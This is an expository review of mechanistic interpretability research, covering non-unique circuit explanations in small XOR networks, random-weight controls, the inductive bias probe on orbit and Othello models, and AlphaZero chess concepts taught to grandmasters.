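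Changing the cut-off produces more variants. One first-layer neuron in this network had three activation levels, for zero, one and two true inputs. A cut-off of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate, and a cut-off of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate. Each label merges two of the three levels, and each can belong to a consistent mapping if another neuron has the opposite label.

Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. For example, two interpretations of one circuit give the same output for all four inputs, but would give different outputs if one neuron indicated that exactly one input was true while another indicated that both were. The totals therefore exaggerate the number of substantially different algorithms. Interpretations that place OR in different locations differ more seriously, because they assign different functions to the neurons.

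The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low, if anything, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits.

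The number of explanations depended partly on training. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training on some inputs more often than others increased both numbers. Training for longer, to a very low error, slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms.

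The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 perfect ones in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit of this kind, it has at least 3,209.

### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

In the XOR searches, each gate belonged to particular neurons. Researchers studying larger networks often let a variable spread over many neurons. They rotate the activations, swap some of the rotated numbers, and rotate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function can take the place of the rotation. They proved that such a function can then give a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same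 task, on five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that if every input produces its own activations, a flexible enough function can identify the input from them. It can then compute the algorithm's variables itself and, after a swap, produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The match is perfect, but it comes from the function that the researcher added.

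The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible non-linear functions, the IIA reached 100% on language models with random weights. The algorithm could also be matched to small trained models that never learned the task.

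Restricting the functions to rotations and similar linear maps restores much of the test's value as evidence, because a linear map can't do all the computation itself. On the same task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's did. Success with a linear map, as in the Othello edits that added a single direction, is therefore better evidence than success with an unrestricted function.

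But the restriction assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly. A network could fail the test because it doesn't use the variable or because it encodes the variable non-linearly. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the variables were mainly in the earlier layers. But non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. Linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so even they may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

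An explanation of how the model tracks names should work for any name, so another check is to test it on new names. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear function on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. A function that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorised something about them.

### Controls with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes also running each method on networks with random weights.

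The researchers trained probes on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then reset the model's weights at random 100 times and trained new probes each time. The test is

p = (1 + k)/(100 + 1),

where k is the number of random networks whose probe did at least as well as the trained model's. If none did, p is about 0.01, which would be good evidence that training made a difference.

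Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT model did better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the networks with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Much of this information is already in the words, and a random network can pass it on. The sentiment probe's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment, though the result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about it.

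In a third test, on the locations of places, the researchers kept the trained representations of the words and randomised only the layers that process them. Those representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the final layers, the fully trained model did clearly better than the one with random layers, so training the layers had helped.

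Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This differs from the salmon result because those networks do compute the gate, so they must have some mechanism for it. A control with random weights can show when an explanation fits a network with no relevant mechanism, but it gives no basis for choosing between two explanations of a network that has one.

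### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many explanations may not matter if each one allows useful predictions and control. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to switch off OR in the hand-built network can use either p or q.

This reply works only for predictions on which the explanations agree. If OR is at p, NAND is at r and q plays no part, changing q should have no effect. But changing q from 1 to 0 when one input is true makes the output false. The IIA test did not detect this because it never changed a neuron that the explanation left out.

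Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here, since p and q are equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an even smaller case, in which a network copies its one input to A and B and then computes "A OR B". A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both have zero error, and no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them. More interventions can rule out both circuits. Setting A to true when the input is false makes the output true, which the circuit with only B can't predict. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the explanation that includes both A and B.

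Applying this approach to the hand-built XOR network has a less expected result. The obvious repair is to have two OR gates, at p and q, and a NAND gate at r. Now consider two interventions:

| Intervention | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true input, with q taken from a run with none | 1 | 0 | 0 | false |
| No true inputs, with p taken from a run with one | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |

NAND is true in both rows because the inputs that set r were not both true. All three gates therefore have the same values in the two rows, yet the outputs differ. No single cut-off for r fixes this, because the network uses all three levels of r. A better explanation is that r counts the true inputs and the output neuron adds up the evidence. The original search couldn't have found this explanation because it considered only candidates made of true-or-false gates, which were part of the analyst's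 ontology.

In large networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied a limited version of this problem in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often changed the answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

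The full group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it on their own. This was more common when the model was less confident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, so the problem isn't limited to tiny networks.

Yavuz also shows why the type of intervention matters. In a simpler task about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model's preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

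### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two circuits can also contain different connections and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in a sequence. They used words ranging from rare to very common to see whether word frequency affected which circuits they found.

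In the largest model, two circuits for different frequencies shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits for the same frequency shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the extraction method. Connections found for only one frequency also helped with the others, giving between 81% and 97% of the benefit. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of their performance. The same tests found a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so they can detect different mechanisms. The tests didn't cover differences inside individual components.

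*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis instead of the words, and its result is less reassuring. Mahale extracted circuits from GPT-2 for the task with two names, using different published methods for removing connections and scoring circuits. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. The circuits' behaviour also agreed little more than by chance (0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The most common conclusion was that early layers were mainly responsible for the behaviour, and the next most common was that late layers were.

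These results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted all 75 circuits with the same method and checked that each one worked well, while Mahale compared methods that define a good circuit differently. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small may capture different pieces of one mechanism. His study covers only one model and one task, but it shows that a single circuit can be a poor guide even to which half of a network matters.

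### Saying that a network contains a part

A perfect score on one test is, by itself, weak evidence that a network contains an OR gate. Support for the claim also depends on which mappings the test allowed, whether a random network would have passed, and whether changing the neurons outside the supposed gate has the effects that the explanation predicts.

A researcher who can't narrow the candidates to one can still report what they have in common. In the second XOR network, all 12 perfect placements used the same first-layer neuron to separate "both inputs true" from everything else. They differed in which neuron they labeled OR and in whether they labeled the shared neuron AND or NAND. The evidence for that neuron's role is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single location of OR, at least among explanations built from logic gates.

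## A model that predicts planetary orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse around the sun, which allowed astronomers to predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also comes to rely on the quantities in Newton's law. Their network was far too large for the kind of exhaustive search that Méloux and colleagues had run on the XOR networks, so they tested its behaviour by training it on new tasks.

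They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. The network received each position as two tokens, because the researchers had divided each axis into 7,000 bins. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

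In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position follows from the system's *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But good predictions don't show that a network uses this state, since Kepler made good predictions without it.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Anyone who learns a task from a few examples has to guess the remaining cases. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to guess in one way rather than another. The *inductive bias probe* measures this tendency in a network, and is simplest when there is a limited number of states:

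1. The researcher chooses a set of states and works out which state each input leads to.
2. They invent a task by giving each state a random answer, 0 or 1, and label a small number of inputs accordingly.
3. They train the network a little further on those examples (*fine-tuning*) and record its answers for other inputs.
4. They return to the original network and repeat the process with new random answers.

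Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each. A network that relies on the chosen states should give the same answer to any two inputs that share a state, whatever the task. If two inputs have different states, its answers should differ in some tasks. The two scores are

R-IB = average of 1[m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − average of 1[m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs in different states

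Here m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer for input x, and 1[…] is again 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Both averages run over all the tasks. R-IB is low if the network splits the analyst's states, and D-IB is low if it merges them.

Suppose a walker starts on square 1 of a line of five squares. The instructions "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to square 2, while "right, right" leads to square 3. A network might give these answers after fine-tuning on four tasks:

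| Task | "right" (square 2) | "right, right, left" (square 2) | "right, right" (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network's answers for the two routes to square 2 match in three of four tasks, so R-IB is 0.75. Its answers for square 2 and square 3 differ in three of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. Even a perfect network would average only 0.5 for D-IB, because two random answers agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

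### The orbit model and Newton's state

Two planets almost never have exactly the same state, so the orbit experiment used a graded version of the probe. Each task asked for a weighted sum of the six numbers in the Newtonian state: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. If the network relied on that state, its answers for two inputs should have been close whenever the oracle's were. But it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

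Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points as examples. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To describe its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

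| Sample | Best formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the two bodies. Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from the true state, so the search method did not cause the errors.

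The researchers concluded that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were random selections from the same test systems, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. It seems more likely that its predictions followed no simple formula, and that the search fitted different chance patterns in each sample.

The network also could not have learned the planet's mass from most of these orbits, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whether its mass is doubled or halved. The oracle was given the mass. This can't explain all of the failure, though. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, which removes the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. That network did badly on the probe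 too, and the formula for its forces was m₁/eʳ.

### Positions that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the simpler version of the probe on the line of squares and on Othello, where the state was the full board. Before fine-tuning, their Othello transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.703 for R-IB and 0.624 for D-IB. A transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 0.708 for R-IB and 0.843 for D-IB. The trained network's lower D-IB score means that learning to predict moves had made it more likely to treat different boards as the same.

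The researchers suspected that the model merged boards with the same legal next moves. This grouping is coarser than the board states, because many boards allow the same moves. On the line of five squares, there are three groups: square 1, which allows no move left; square 5, which allows no move right; and squares 2, 3 and 4, which allow every move. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for states with the same legal moves and states with different ones, using five network designs.

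| Network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network was worse at separating states that allow the same moves. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

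Networks with these scores can still make the finer distinctions. On the line, "right, right" is possible from square 2 but not from square 4, so a network that merged the two completely would soon lose track of where the line ends. The transformer never lost track of it, and its score for squares with the same moves is well above 0, the score for a network that always merges them.

Linear probes had already read the discs from another Othello model with over 99% accuracy. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help to reconcile the two results. In their Othello model, probes read squares that affect the legal next moves more accurately than other squares, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They then retrained the model and traced how each training step contributed to what the probes read. Learning to predict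 the next move made only the squares that affect it easier to read. The other squares became easier to read because later predictions can draw on them and because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game.

Even a network that represents every disc could score badly on the Othello test. The tasks gave each board a random answer, so one board's answer can't be used to predict the answer for a nearly identical board. The network might still give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, which would lower its D-IB. Training on Othello moves helped considerably with more natural tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to identify which colour had more discs, accuracy was 95.6% with that training and 75.4% without it.

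### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model failed, starting with its division of each axis into 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the published model, the best linear probe for a bin's position had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit read through that probe became four fuzzy clouds. Such inaccurate positions would make it difficult to calculate a distance, and therefore a gravitational force.

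In smaller experiments on a wave in one dimension, they measured how the map's error depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Fewer bins therefore give a better map, but they make each position less precise.

Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up as a network predicted one step after another, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With the best amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins.

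Accurate coordinates were still not enough to produce Newton's description. The result also depended on the *context length*, the number of past positions the network could use. The researchers trained linear probes for the force and for the ellipse (its two axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation).

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
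| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these lengths, the networks moved steadily from one description to the other. A standard approximation shows why two positions favour force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Here Δt is the time between positions, and acceleration is force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line. For example, suppose a planet travels around a circle of radius 1, is now at (1, 0), and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull gives an acceleration of 1 towards the centre, and Δt is 0.2, so the planet ends up 0.04 to the left of that point, at (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct position on the circle. The straight-line part is easy for a network to calculate, so the force is the main thing it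 has to learn.

Given 100 past positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it. This averages out noise, and the networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately.

### Kepler's variables as an alternative to Newton's

Liu and colleagues kept the sun's mass the same in every system, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where the planet is on it. Those two facts, together with the direction of travel, also determine the position and velocity. A network that uses ellipses therefore hasn't necessarily lost any information about the planet.

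They do differ in which situations they make similar. In the table below, A and B are half a lap apart on the same circular orbit, while C is at the same point as A but moving slightly faster.

| Planet | Position | Velocity | Half the ellipse's long axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 4 |
| B | (−4, 0) | (0, −0.5) | 4 |
| C | (4, 0) | (0, 0.6) | 7.1 |

In Newton's variables, A is close to C and far from B. A network that generalised from the shape of the orbit would treat A and B alike and separate them from C. It would do badly on the orbit version of the probe, because the tasks in that version are weighted sums of Newton's variables. The version for a limited number of states avoids this problem because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, it depends only on which states are equal and so gives equivalent descriptions the same score.

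In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the new paper, Liu argues that "world models are not unique" and that the Keplerian one is valid. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* is less even-handed and describes the aim as learning the "veridical world model". In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) offers a standard for understanding that both the Keplerian and Newtonian models would meet. On his account, a system understands something if its internal model captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and such understanding comes in degrees. The Keplerian model clearly qualifies, since an ellipse summarises a whole orbit in a few numbers. Freeborn also argues that networks' representations often don't align with the natural variables of their subject.

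The natural variables depend on the range of situations the network must predict. For one planet and one sun, the ellipse stays fixed while the force keeps changing, and the ellipse gives better predictions from noisy data. If a second planet pulls noticeably on the first, the ellipse changes, and calculating how it changes requires forces. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where continuing a curve fails. Kepler's variables therefore rival forces as a description of the orbits in these experiments, and become inadequate only when the network must predict other kinds of motion.

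Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own networks, not in the original orbit model with 7,000 bins, whose map of space was poor for either purpose. They also relied on linear probes and did no interventions. A natural next step would be to run the inductive bias probe on the 100-position network with two sets of tasks, one based on ellipses and the other on forces. If the network generalises from ellipses, it should do much better on the ellipse tasks.

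### Leaving the states open

The probe shows how a network groups situations without anyone looking inside it, but it uses the analyst's states both to label the tasks and to compute the scores. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for finding the exact representation a network uses. They had to think of grouping situations by legal moves before they could test for it.

An analyst could instead assign random answers to individual inputs, fine-tune the network on some of them, and record how often each pair of the other inputs gets the same answer. Inputs that nearly always agree would form a group. A network that generalised by legal moves on the line of squares would produce three groups, with squares 2, 3 and 4 together, even if nobody had proposed that partition. The method could also reveal whether a network splits a square according to the route taken, or groups planets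 by orbit rather than by position. It could not distinguish two descriptions that produce exactly the same groups, although graded similarities might, as with planets A, B and C.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), gives another way to find a network's own groups. It compares two sequences by the continuations that the network accepts after each. Squares 2 and 4 would then count as different, because "right, right" can follow only one of them. The paper scores these groups against the true states, but finding them doesn't require knowing those states. The analyst still has to decide what counts as accepting a continuation, because these networks give every sequence some probability.

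Groups found by fine-tuning would also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 labelled examples per task, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363, so it mostly treated different boards as the same. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.578 and 0.853, so it separated different boards much better but also split identical ones more often. A grouping that appeared with only one of these numbers of examples would be weak evidence about how the original network divides the game.

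## AlphaZero's chess concepts and whether people can learn them

The inductive bias probe can test only groupings that a researcher has already thought of. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead looked inside a chess network for ideas that nobody had named, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The network is part of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue.

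McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first version 2023) looked for concepts that human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that must be useful for some task and should contain nothing irrelevant.

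### Comparing a good plan with a worse one

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer. To find a direction, they take the line of play that AlphaZero rates best from some position and compare it with a worse line from the same search. If an idea motivates the better line, it should be more strongly present there. They therefore look for the smallest list of weights v that satisfies

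v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the better line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse line. "Smallest" means that the absolute values of the weights have the lowest possible sum, which tends to leave most weights at zero. (A v of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a usable version has to require some minimum gap.)

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the required gap is 1.

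| Step | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |

The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 at both steps. It uses only the first activation, which is clearly higher in the better line at both steps.

When a plan aims to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally and compared each best line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

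The search uses no human labels, but it makes several assumptions, including that concepts are linear and involve few units. The assumption about units strongly affects which direction the method finds, because a great many would fit. One of the layers searched has 16,384 activations, and each pair of lines supplies only one condition per move. The direction found is worth taking seriously only if it also picks out something in other positions.

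The researchers therefore searched for more positions in which the same v separated AlphaZero's best line from a worse one at every step. They turned these *prototypes* into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. To favour advanced ideas, they had started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker.

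### Teaching another network

Next, they checked whether a concept could help another network. The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version, the "teacher", on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes by minimising

loss = Σₓ Σₘ T(m|x) log(T(m|x)/S(m|x)),

where T(m|x) and S(m|x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to move m in position x. The loss is zero when the two agree on every probability. The researchers then measured how often the student and teacher had the same top move on prototypes that the student had not seen.

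For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes learned that concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than the comparison students did. The prototypes were evidently good training material in general, so some of the gain probably had nothing to do with the particular concept.

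### Novelty compared with human games

The researchers tested for novelty by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those from the grandmasters' games in 7,857. In another, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The network's inputs for the two sets of positions varied in about the same number of directions (728 and 730).

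For each set of games, they then found directions that together describe its activations, and asked which set was better at rebuilding a concept's direction v:

novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

The error is the squared distance between v and the closest combination of the k directions. Suppose k is 1, v is (0, 1), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0.6, 0.8). The human direction is perpendicular to v, so its error is 1. The best multiple of AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of 0.36, so the novelty is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every value of k they tried.

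This score is less subjective than asking someone whether an idea seems new, but it compares games rather than what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely reach a position that calls for it. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's own games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage.

### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

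| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Everyone improved, and the overall share of solved puzzles rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but treating each concept as one observation would raise it to at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the published figure suggests.

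A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The players may have got used to the format, or learned that the answer was usually a strange-looking quiet move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but they think players at this level are hard to influence in this way because such players routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the AI researcher Donald Michie's standard for an "ultra-strong" machine learner, which must communicate what it has learned in a form that improves people's performance beyond what they could achieve without it. A test of AlphaZero against this standard could add two comparison groups. One would solve two rounds of puzzles without seeing any solutions, to measure the effect of practice. The other would study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final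 test. If the second group improved as much as players who had studied the right prototypes, those players had learned about AlphaZero's style in general. The study made a comparison of this kind for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. If Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, the bishop retreats to e3 anyway, so White seems to have gained nothing.

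The difference is the pawn on h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed. Later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six in the usual count. White gets no immediate return and goes on developing pieces. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't.

Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines old ideas, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards, and called one of the plans useful but "not natural".

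The concept is harder to define. In another of its puzzles, White moves the queen to d2 and prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit much good chess, and they admit that the common element may not be immediately clear. They also found links between this direction and human-labelled concepts such as space, but those labels came from a list people had written. The grandmaster could have learned to find both moves without grouping the two positions together.

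### What the filters remove

The grandmasters saw only a small and unusual selection of the candidate concepts. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 20 in every 1,000 would pass both. The grandmasters' success is therefore evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but we can't use it to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

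The 97.6% are not necessarily unlearnable, though. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to their rule for choosing a student, which required the student to disagree with the teacher on most prototypes. They also say that many of the original candidates were already known to players or applied to only one position.

Testing people on the rejected candidates would help only a little, because failure is hard to interpret. A grandmaster might fail because four examples were too few, the candidate was noise, or people can't learn the idea. The most informative cases would be concepts that networks learn easily but people don't, even with long and varied teaching. Grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, even though a student network had learned them. Four puzzles per concept are far too few to tell why.

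Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people could never understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in a model. They think interpretability depends on some version of this conjecture, but they do not argue that it is true.

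*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI organises its knowledge by distinctions that people don't have access to. It contrasts this with scientific hypotheses that current researchers would be unlikely to propose but could understand once someone had stated them. The bishop move looks like the chess equivalent of such a hypothesis, because the grandmaster did not find it but could follow the reasoning afterwards.

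### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly because any description in words would make a new concept sound like an old one. They remark that a truly new concept may need a new term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) builds on this point to argue more generally for coining new words, or *neologisms*.

The concepts that machines have form one set, M, and those that humans have form another, H. Some concepts belong only to machines (M − H), some only to humans (H − M), and some to both (M ∩ H). Researchers mostly look for the shared ones, and a familiar label makes it easy to believe they have found one. For example, OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron" in 2017, a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M",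 as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

Network Dissection labelled one unit "dog", although it also responded to horses. Calling it "dog-M" would at least prompt someone to check what else activates it. But the example doesn't fit neatly into a picture of two sets, one of human concepts and one of machine concepts, because "dog-M" is neither the human concept nor wholly separate from it. Hewitt and colleagues themselves expect that most concepts that seem to be shared would differ on close inspection. If so, very little belongs strictly to both sets, and it is more useful to ask whether a machine's category is narrower than ours, broader, or only partly overlaps with it.

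They also argue that words encourage a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be needed, while a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. Words can also be combined, so a grandmaster who knows "fork" and "pin" can describe a new position in a sentence.

### Scale and existing vocabulary

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines outperform people. They consider the objection that it will close by itself because larger models keep getting better at things people do. They reply that models still react in baffling ways to small changes in their input. For example, a meaningless word in a prompt can lead to a serious mistake.

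The second part of this reply is doubtful, because better performance doesn't require different concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that early chess programs relied on human knowledge and became superhuman by examining far more positions. AlphaZero is superhuman too, and McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in it.

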